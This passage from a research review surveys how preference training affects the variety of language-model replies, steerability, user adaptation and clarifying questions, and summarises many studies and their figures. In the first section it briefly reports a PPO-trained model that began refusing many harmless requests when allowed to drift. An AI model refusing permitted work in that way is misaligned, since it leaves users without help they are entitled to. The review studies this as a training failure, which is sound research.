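All six were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of prompt, but DPO and KTO held up best on unfamiliar ones. DPO and KTO replies were often less concise than SFT's, while PPO's were more concise. Janiak and colleagues also scored "proactivity", which they use to mean offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request, not asking questions. DPO maintained proactivity best on unfamiliar prompts, helped by its long replies, but PPO best balanced proactivity and brevity.

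The overall variety score was similar for all six methods, but it averages measures of wording, meaning and logical relation, so it can hide a change in one of them. Embedding distance, taken alone, fell below the SFT level for every method except ORPO. The judge was another language model, which agreed with people on 85% of proactivity judgements but only 63% of conciseness judgements.

These results support the idea that preference training can bring large benefits for a modest loss of variety, but they don't show that excess is rare. When Janiak and colleagues let the PPO model move further from its starting point, it began to refuse many more harmless requests, so they chose a KL penalty that kept the divergence below 6. The finished model refused at most about 5% of harmless requests, but only because its trainers had looked for the problem and limited the divergence to avoid it.

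### Who decides which replies are good

A program either runs or it doesn't, so the threshold for code doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For stories, Shypula and colleagues used a language model to judge quality, much as Lake and colleagues did for helpfulness. If such a judge favors familiar text, as the raters do, it may give a strange but excellent story a low score, and the measure of quality-adjusted variety then won't register the loss of that story. The same could happen with clarifying questions. A judge that checks for a complete dinner menu would probably fail "How many people are coming?", so a model could stop asking such questions without any drop in its quality-adjusted variety.

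In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic judges agree with people on open-ended requests. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of replies. Reward models and language-model judges agreed with people much less when the replies were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

Some of that drop is a statistical effect. When people rate replies almost equally, a judge has little real difference to detect, so chance has more influence on the result. The finding suggests that judges are least reliable on close calls, but it doesn't show that they are biased against unusual replies. A fixed quality threshold will turn some of these close calls into failures.

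### One user's reply and everyone's replies

Even a perfect threshold would not account for the effect of many people receiving similar good replies. Jiang and colleagues sent 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, to 25 models and collected 50 replies per request from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' replies was 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another assistant might not bring much variety. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word. A user might be happy with that motto but like it less after seeing it on someone else's page.

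These similarity scores exaggerate how often models repeat an idea. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, about 0.11, though they note that this only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison and found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs of replies to the same request, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A real effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggests.

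Language models still vary their metaphors about time, although most include a river. Jiang and colleagues saw two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and found that 80.5% included a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, followed by a long list of rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example favours the critics.

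People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether thirty students writing without help would do better. The studies also don't show that preference training is to blame, because they didn't compare the assistants with their base models. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data and alignment among the possible causes but don't settle on one.

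The similarity of an assistant's responses across users is also weak evidence of how it treats any one user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a system can offer a wide range of views across its users and still respond badly when one user expresses their own view.

Users can shift the default to some extent. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery, or told the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more replies became hard to classify. Most people who want a metaphor probably won't ask so carefully, so the default still determines much of what they get.

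## Whether models lose variety only or also the ability to adapt

An assistant that suggests lamb nine times out of ten does little harm if it switches to a mushroom tart when the user mentions that their mother is vegetarian. People who think narrowing is mostly useful rely on this ability to adapt, because they defend the narrow default as a fallback for when the assistant knows nothing about the user. Their case is much weaker if the training that narrows the default also makes the assistant respond less to what the user tells it.

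We can't tell from the formula for the solution to the RLHF objective whether models also lose the ability to adapt, because the formula treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to give one answer in one situation can change what it does in another.

Dierking and colleagues call it default collapse when a model's replies to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss when telling the model to take another perspective works less well than before.

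### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether default collapse comes with steerability loss by training models to take one side of everyday disagreements about values. They used multiple-choice questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference: individualism, acceptance of hierarchy, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence.

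They trained one copy of a model towards each side of each dimension, for a total of twelve runs per setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Each run used only 219 to 254 questions. For testing, they held out every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics. They also varied the length of training and the KL penalty, and made some of the preference labels in RLHF disagree with the rest.

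The table shows how Llama 3.1 changed under SFT and after a repair described below. The last column is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 7, of how well free-form answers followed an instruction to take a given side.

| Llama 3.1 | Picks the trained side by default | Follows instructions for both sides | Recognises both sides | Free-form rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 6.28 |
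| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 5.85 |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% | 6.63 |

Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 updates, each on a single question. It ended at about 1% on work and family questions too, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. When steering failed, the model picked the side it had been trained to pick, whichever side the prompt called for, even though the prompt included an instruction to follow the stated principle without exception.

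Free-form answers changed later and less than multiple-choice answers. When models were told to argue for the side that training discouraged, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.94 after 48 updates and to 5.12 by the end, on a scale where 4 means a balanced answer. GPT-4.1 mini's rating fell only at the last two checkpoints. So a model that almost never picked the discouraged option from a list of two could still argue for it, though less firmly. People mostly ask chatbots for free-form answers, so users would probably notice a smaller change than the multiple-choice figures suggest.

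The DPO results show most clearly that a model can lose variety and still adapt when instructed. Default responses lost almost all their variety at every setting of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\lambda = 2$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the more typical setting, steerability fell below 25%.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. With weaker penalties, the model defaulted to the trained side more often, on 52% of questions at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 92% at $\lambda = 0.001$, and multiple-choice steerability fell faster. In free-form answers, however, steerability fell with longer training but not with weaker penalties, and it ended lower at $\lambda = 0.1$ (4.31) than at $\lambda = 0.001$ (5.38).

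The form of the penalty may explain this. Ordinary RLHF penalises any change in the probabilities of the model's replies, but this version penalised only changes in the relative probabilities of the two answers. The penalty did not stop the models from changing in other ways, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the trained models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13% on average. Some of the loss under RLHF may therefore be general damage rather than the loss of a particular perspective.

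Disagreement in the labels made the model's default less one-sided only when the labels were almost evenly split. When 75% of the labels favored one side, the default at the weakest penalty was as one-sided as when the labels were unanimous. When 55% did, the model still took the majority side on 70% of questions.

These results all come from deliberately one-sided training. Each model saw only questions on a single dimension, without the instruction-following practice that real post-training includes, and Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training and was highly steerable before the experiment began, which counts against applying the result directly to commercial assistants.

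### Whether the model can't comply or won't

Dierking and colleagues used their recognition test to find out whether the models could no longer identify which action an instruction called for, or could identify it but still chose the other one. Recognition and steerability fell together during training, and on most of the questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too.

They then trained the fully trained Llama models further on recognition questions alone, covering both sides. Steerability returned to slightly above its original level (last row of the table), and free-form answers also recovered. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it, though it fell to 35% in one of the twelve runs. A developer could therefore keep a one-sided default and restore the user's ability to override it.

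It is less clear that the models lost steerability because they stopped recognising the opposing view. The recognition and steering prompts are worded very similarly, so practice at one may help with the other. Before any training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both instructions without passing the test that supposedly measures whether it could.

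A repeat of the experiment with political survey questions also did not fit the pattern. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability, to 66%. Perhaps recognition training works mainly by making the model respond to the stated principle again.

### Choosing the mix of default perspectives

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. Stance-distribution matching, the other remedy that Dierking and colleagues propose, is meant for the default itself. The developer chooses a target $q(s)$, the share of replies that should take each perspective $s$, and adds a second penalty, with weight $w$, for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would end with shares $p(s)$, the new best solution has shares

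$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\rho}\,q(s)^{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{w}{w+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a model with ordinary training produces a lamb menu 99% of the time and a vegetarian menu 1% of the time, and the developer wants 60% and 40%. With $w = \lambda$, the share of lamb menus falls to 92%. With $w = 9\lambda$, it falls to 70%. The relative probabilities of menus of the same kind don't change, so the lamb menu that scored best is still the most likely lamb menu.

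In practice, a language model identifies the prompts the target mix of stances applies to and classifies the stance of each reply. In two trial runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL divergence between the model's mix and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. On a second dimension, which had a one-sided reward and no target, the model's default became as one-sided as it usually does.

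Because the practical version adds up stances across all relevant prompts, a model could hit the target exactly even if it always suggested lamb for anniversaries and vegetarian food for birthdays. The trial runs also didn't test whether the method preserves steerability, so for now it is a remedy only for default collapse.

### Learning what someone wants from examples

Few users state a principle, so Sorensen and colleagues tested how well models predict a person's next answer from earlier ones. Their Spectrum Suite has more than 90 tasks, which include survey answers, ratings and choices. They compared the base and released versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1.

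In 76 comparisons on questions with a fixed set of answers, the released model was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 and more accurate in 7, with no significant difference in 33 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven gains were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what these models had been trained for. On eight ordinary tasks with a single right answer, the released models used the examples about as well as the base models did, or better. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons, fell in 2 and didn't change significantly in 13.

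This contrast is the best evidence that released assistants are worse at learning about a particular person without being worse at using examples in general. The size of the effect is less impressive than the count, since the released models' average accuracy was only about 1% below the base models' on the multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out for final testing. The released models' prediction loss was more than twice as high, mostly because they were overconfident. Overconfidence could still matter in conversation, because an assistant that is too sure of what someone wants may not check.

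The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, and older evidence suggests that imitation alone can cause a related problem. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on examples with flipped labels, such as film reviews that praise the film but are labeled "negative". A model that learns from the examples should flip its own labels too. After instruction tuning, a form of SFT, models were worse at this than their base versions and tended to keep the labels' usual meanings.

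*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests why SFT might do this. In three common training datasets, few replies depended on text the user had supplied, so a model could learn to give that text less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on it improved the trained models' performance on tasks that required using such text.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training also restored the lost ability to follow flipped labels. The training examples used arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model could learn their meaning only from context, and none of the examples had flipped labels.

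Sorensen and colleagues designed their own remedy, Spectrum Tuning, along similar lines. Each training text starts with a description of a task, followed by many examples from one source in random order, such as one person's answers to a survey. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so the best prediction spreads probability over all the answers people might give. As it sees more answers, it can improve its predictions by fitting them to that particular person.

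Models trained this way from the base version predicted people about as accurately as the base models did, and their confidence usually matched their accuracy better. They also gave a wider variety of valid replies. When the prompt only described the task, they gave an average of 37 different valid replies out of 100, compared with 6 for the base models and 12 for the released assistants.

Spectrum Tuning also worked on the released assistants. It cut their prediction loss on the multiple-choice tasks from 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times, and raised their number of different valid replies from 12 to 33. Evidently, the assistants could still learn to adapt in this way after post-training. But Spectrum-tuned models aren't finished assistants. They did worse than the released versions on general tests with single right answers and often ignored requests such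 as "in five words".

### Where preference training helps

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found that models responded better to instructions after DPO than before it, which is evidence against the idea that preference training itself makes models harder to steer. They asked models to write statements from the point of view of a person with a given background and opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported that opinion or the opposite one, and its judgments closely matched people's.

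The share of statements that supported the right opinion averaged 81.1% for models trained with SFT, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with RLHF. The RLHF models were Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which had different training data, so the fairest comparison is between Tulu 2 models with and without DPO. The study gives separate averages for personas involving politics, race and gender at two model sizes, and DPO raised all 18, including those for people whose opinions are unusual for their group.

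The RLHF models were easier to steer and could take on more or less any opinion, but the statements they wrote for a given persona were up to 58.2% less varied, as measured by embedding distance. A model's default opinion was a poor predictor of which way it was easier to steer. Of two opposing opinions, the one it chose in a multiple-choice survey was the easier one to steer it towards only 51.5% of the time.

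These results conflict with the Dierking experiments less than they seem to. Tulu 2's preference data rewarded good answers to many kinds of request, and good answers usually follow the prompt. Dierking and colleagues' data rewarded one opinion whatever the question. The content of the preferences therefore seems to matter more for steerability than whether a model learns from preferences at all.

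### Describing a range without producing it

Some requests call for a range of replies rather than a single adjustment. For example, a researcher simulating a survey might ask a model to answer as a 40-year-old teacher a hundred times, hoping the answers will vary as real teachers' answers do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that the answers don't vary this way.

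In the simplest test, researchers told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The model responded to the instruction by always giving the likelier answer, but it never produced the requested mix.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as half the total difference between the requested and actual shares. A model that always answers A in the 70/30 task has an error of 0.30. Across five such tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time produced average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves, reduced the error to 0.03.

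The prompt already contained the right percentages and the model only had to lay them out again, which makes that contrast less striking. The survey test is more informative because GPT-4o had to estimate Americans' answers to 100 Pew Research Center opinion questions without being told them. Its error was 0.46 when it answered once for each of 100 invented respondents, and 0.22 when it described how Americans would answer. In a smaller test with 50 repeats of each combination of respondent and question, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. Each invented respondent was only a short list of traits such as age, income and party, and people who share those traits disagree, though any one real person might well be that consistent.

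Post-training made the problem worse, though base models weren't good at the task either. For OLMo 2, whose developers released each stage, the average error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Mistral's base model had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for its instruction-tuned model, which had SFT but no RLHF according to its public description. Preference training contributes to this failure but isn't necessary for it.

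The base models received three worked examples and the tuned models an ordinary chat prompt, which could account for some of the gap. To address this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights, moving gradually from OLMo 2's base weights to its SFT weights and then a quarter of that distance further. The error rose from 0.24 at the base weights to 0.32 at the SFT weights and 0.41 at the furthest point. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect on Qwen 2.5, so additional training isn't harmful in itself.

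Newer models differ from one another. On the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, close to the target of 70%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time.

### Whether the range is lost or hard to reach

The accurate descriptions, like the success of Verbalized Sampling, suggest that much of the range survives post-training. Jang and colleagues recovered part of it without asking for a description, by varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the invented respondent's details in the prompt. The survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and the gaps between Democratic and Republican respondents came closer to the real ones. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. If rewording and rearranging the prompt had only added noise, the party gaps should have shrunk or stayed as inaccurate as before.

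Tuned models may still understate disagreement when they describe how a group would answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. It let the tuned models state percentages, the format that suits them best, and took the base models' answers directly from their token probabilities. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them on questions where people were divided. In the paper's analysis, tuned models gained from following instructions better and lost from concentrating too much on a few answers. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model answered in different ways.

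When Jang and colleagues asked for the same list of 20 answers ten times, the model gave the answers in almost the same order each time. It was reproducing one fixed arrangement with the right proportions rather than choosing afresh. Such a list is useful to someone who wants ideas to pick from, but it doesn't help in a conversation that needs one unpredictable reply.

### Which kinds of adaptation suffer

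The ability to follow an explicit instruction holds up best. The serious losses come from training that rewarded only one side of an issue, and SFT caused them as readily as DPO and RLHF did. The same ability improved with training on Tulu 2's broader preference data. Nobody has shown that commercial assistants receive enough one-sided training to lose this ability in general, although they could lose it on particular subjects where their developers always reward the same stance.

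Models' ability to adapt to a person from examples is more fragile. Released assistants are somewhat worse at this than base models and much too confident, but the evidence doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. The ability to produce a range of answers across separate replies declines most, and it declines at every training stage researchers have measured, including those that don't use preferences.

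Retraining restored much of what was missing in every experiment that tried it, so "hard to reach" is a better description than "lost". This helps developers more than users, who can only change their prompts. Users can ask for a list or state a principle, but first they have to realise that the assistant could have replied differently.

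## Whether preference training discourages questions and mutual adjustment in dialogue

Users can correct an assistant's wrong assumption only if they notice it. In ordinary conversation, people use questions and small signals such as "I see" to check that they have the common ground they need, meaning things that both speakers know and know they share. In one online English lesson, a student described being the leader of their class, a bit like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked whether that was like a head girl. If the teacher had guessed wrong, the student could have said so before the lesson moved on. At the same point in the conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked that the role was a big responsibility, a reply that would have sounded fine whether or not the model had understood the role.

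### How much less models check

The example comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who provide the most direct early evidence on this question. They compared GPT-3.5's replies with the human messages at the same points in 300 conversations, 100 of each of three kinds. On average, GPT-3.5's replies were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The table shows the share of messages that contained each act.

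| Conversations | Speaker | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Emotional support | GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Teaching | Human | 12.0% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Teaching | GPT-3.5 | 11.6% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | Human | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion | GPT-3.5 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0% |

The 77.5% figure weights the three acts equally, so clarification accounts for a third of it even though people seldom clarified anything. Adding up the acts in each row instead gives a shortfall of 73% in emotional support, 76% in persuasion and 45% in teaching, where GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

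The acknowledgement figures include only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. A supporter's message that said only "I see" counted, but a model's message that expressed sympathy and then offered three suggestions did not. Shaikh and colleagues also read 160 messages where a person had used a grounding act and the model hadn't. The most common omission, at 44%, was an acknowledgement that showed empathy. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the model writes longer messages.

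### What SFT and preference training changed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked follow-up questions less than half as often as GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure. This suggested that the newer training discouraged questions, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training for others to check this. So Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves, first with SFT and then with DPO, and tested it on the emotional-support conversations.

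More SFT had no measurable effect on how well the timing of the model's grounding acts matched people's, but more DPO made the match worse. The correlation between the number of DPO steps and agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications, an average of −0.79.

These correlations show that the decline was steady, but they don't measure its size. Kappa fell from 0.18 for the SFT model to 0.15 for the DPO model on follow-up questions, and from 0.27 to 0.19 on acknowledgements, with overlapping margins of error in both cases. DPO also started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement. If that checkpoint had scored well partly by luck, some decline was likely whatever training came next.

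For Mistral, preference training seems to have worsened the timing of grounding acts without making them rarer overall. The DPO model asked follow-up questions in 16% of its messages, compared with 20% for the SFT model. But it acknowledged more often (19%, compared with 12% for the SFT model and 13% for people) and used more clarifications (0.9%, compared with 0.5% for the SFT model). Altogether, it used slightly more grounding acts than the SFT model, but their timing matched people's less closely.

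Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that another team had released for comparing training methods. These models learned from human feedback, whereas the preference data for Mistral were synthetic. The table gives the rate of each act in emotional-support conversations, with kappa in brackets.

| Version | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
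| Base model | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| SFT, then PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |
| Human | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |

Compared with SFT alone, PPO made grounding acts 7.0% rarer on average and DPO made them 12.1% rarer. Kappa fell much more, by 39.0% with PPO and 42.5% with DPO, and fell for all three acts under both methods. This is the best evidence that preference training itself does some harm here. But it comes from one small model and one kind of conversation, and the clarification figures are based on only about 25 messages per version.

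Most of the shortage of follow-up questions existed before preference training. The base model asked follow-up questions little more than half as often as people did, and SFT barely changed that. Preference training then widened the gap by a quarter to a third.

The training data may explain this. Shaikh and colleagues searched the Mistral preference data for questions and found them in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones. Training on these pairs gives a model a weak signal against asking questions. However, the search counted every question, including rhetorical ones, and replies with questions may have been rejected for other reasons. Since the data were synthetic, the difference also doesn't show that people dislike questions. Only 11.83% of the SFT examples contained a question, so the model had few to imitate even before preference training.

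A prompt can make a model ask more questions, but getting it to ask them at the right time is harder. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Agreement with the supporters on when to ask them also rose, from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26. That is a bigger improvement than the researchers' phrase "minimally improved agreement" suggests, and 0.26 was the highest score of any model they tested on these conversations. Clarifications went from none to 1.2% of messages, but agreement on when to make them was slightly worse than chance.

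### What later assistants do

Later studies have mostly looked at finished assistants, so they can show whether the habit persists but not which stage of training caused it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares real conversations with OpenAI models, taken from WildChat and Bing Chat, with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant.

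One study reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but it compares the assistants, which clarified in 2% of their turns, with their own users, who clarified in 6%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so the result doesn't show that chatbots clarify less than a human assistant would.

Other differences are better supported. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The chatbots also acknowledged too much, the opposite of the earlier result for GPT-3.5, probably because repeating part of the user's request now counted as an acknowledgement. Some of the other differences may come from the tasks, which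 varied across the three datasets.

Many requests leave out something important. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of chats, and it labelled more than 23% of them severely under-specified. One user wanted parking near 72nd Street but didn't name the city. GPT-4 usually answered even requests like these directly, and it was more likely to hedge with a long reply covering several possibilities than to ask a short question.

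Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to raters who judge one reply at a time and may find a guess more helpful than a question, but they didn't retrain a model to test that explanation.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), citing documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. The low rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how often current assistants ask, though asking more often doesn't mean they ask at the right moments.

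### Whether models settle on shorter names

People also adjust to each other by changing how they refer to things. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, give the example of a patient at home who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle. After a week, the patient asks for their "back meds". The two have formed a convention, a short name they both understand from their earlier conversations.

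Psychologists study mutual adjustment in dialogue with reference games. A speaker and a listener see the same four similar pictures, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. The speaker describes each picture six times over the game. People's descriptions get shorter with repetition, mostly because they drop words from earlier descriptions instead of introducing new ones.

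Hua and Artzi tested five multimodal models as speakers, and none of them developed shorter, consistent descriptions unprompted. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while two open models mostly repeated themselves. When told to shorten their messages, the first three did, but they kept changing the words, so the listener had to work out each description afresh. They behaved much like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages. As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the game almost as people do, so it could follow another speaker's conventions even though it didn't form its own unprompted.

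Two teams then trained models to form conventions, both using preference optimisation. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) took its preference pairs from 2,000 television scripts. When a character referred to something again with a shorter phrase, the preferred continuation kept the script's wording and the rejected one repeated the longer first phrase. Other pairs taught the model to introduce something properly before using a short name for it.

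Hua and colleagues tested the models on a version of the game with words instead of pictures. Trained versions of Gemma and Llama shortened their messages by 26% and 14% over the game, while the original models often lengthened theirs. People still did better, ending with messages of about 17 characters, compared with 31 for Gemma and 42 for Llama. But this comparison favors people, because it leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues thought these participants had misunderstood the instructions.

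In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a base version of Gemma 3 without human examples of conventions. They had the model write four descriptions of a picture and showed each one to a simulated listener. They labeled the shortest description that worked as preferred, and any that was longer or failed as rejected. In games with human listeners, the trained model's messages shrank by 41% for photographs and 29% for abstract shapes, while the listeners' accuracy rose.

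They also varied what the preferences rewarded. When the pairs rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over the game. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance. Ordinary preference data may resemble the success-only pairs, because raters who see one reply at a time have little reason to reward a short name that makes sense only to the two people talking.

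Learning from preferences therefore doesn't in itself prevent conventions from forming. Some evidence also suggests that the ability is missing before post-training begins. In the games with abstract shapes, Vaduguru and colleagues compared their model with a base model whose image encoder they had adapted to the shapes, and the base model didn't form conventions either. They tested only one base model this way, but the result counts against the idea that preference training removed a skill the model already had.

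Post-training may do more damage to simpler kinds of adjustment. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured how closely models match their conversation partner's style. Models often matched it as much as people do, or more, but instruction-tuned models generally matched it less than their pretrained versions did. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT.

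*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that multimodal agents succeed in reference games without agreeing on names with a particular partner, so success in these games may not show that a model adjusts to its partner. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) finds that LLMs and people can each learn to form conventions, but not with each other.

### Eight users, the same questions

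An assistant that asks many questions can still be inflexible if it asks everyone the same ones. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ask five questions about how a user would like something explained. On one medical problem, it asked eight simulated users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, none of which mattered to any of them. In each conversation, the model carried on even though the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference.

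The experiment shows how reinforcement learning can produce a fixed routine, but it doesn't test RLHF, because the reward came from a GPT-4.1 judge rather than human comparisons. The judge gave one score at the end of each conversation for how well the final explanation fitted the user's profile. Bose and colleagues blame the routine on this sparse reward, since one score after five questions doesn't show which question helped. The KL penalty also had a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to prevent narrowing.

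It is also less clear that reinforcement learning made the model rigid than the results for the eight users suggest. Bose and colleagues measured how often two users who gave different answers to the same question then got different questions. The table compares the trained model with three alternatives: the same model given only a prompt; CollabLLM, a version another team had trained with DPO to be a better conversation partner; and CAPE, the researchers' own method.

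| Problems | Prompt only | Reinforcement learning | CollabLLM | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 17% | 21% | 28% | 49% |
| Mathematics | 29% | 0% | 44% | 39% |
| Social reasoning | 29% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| Common sense | 22% | 22% | 37% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning clearly reduced adaptation only in mathematics. The DPO model adapted more than the prompted model on all four kinds of problem, contrary to what critics of preference training would predict. Unlike ordinary DPO, the DPO model's training used a reward that covered several turns.

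Varying the questions didn't necessarily make them more useful. On a scale where 0 is a generic explanation and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, the DPO model scored 20 to 26, about the same as the prompted model. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 55 to 76, even though it followed a fixed routine. CAPE scored 77 to 87. It first learns which preferences tend to go together, then uses each answer to estimate the others. For example, someone who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. When Bose and colleagues had CAPE pick its questions at random, it did almost as well. What a system infers from the answers seems to matter more than whether it adapts its next question to them.

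### Rewarding questions that turn out to help

If judging one reply at a time undervalues questions, developers can instead judge a question by the response the model gives once the user has answered it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applies this method within preference training. In the dinner example, a labeller who wants a vegetarian meal would compare an immediate menu with the menu they get after answering a question. They prefer the question only if it leads to the meal they wanted and the immediate menu doesn't. Otherwise they prefer the immediate menu, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

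*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar goal without preference pairs. For each task, a small Mistral model has ten short conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-4, which can see the user's profile, writes an ideal answer. The model is then trained to imitate the questions from the conversation that makes this answer most probable. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own final answers.

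Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a model with reinforcement learning on tasks such as restaurant bookings. The reward combined a check of the output's format with a language model's rating of the clarifying question. The reward did not measure whether the booking succeeded, yet the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the conversations didn't get longer. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, had a success rate of 44.1%.

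These results show that small models can learn to ask useful questions after their ordinary post-training. However, both experiments used simulated users, who always answer and never get impatient.

### When users would rather have the answer

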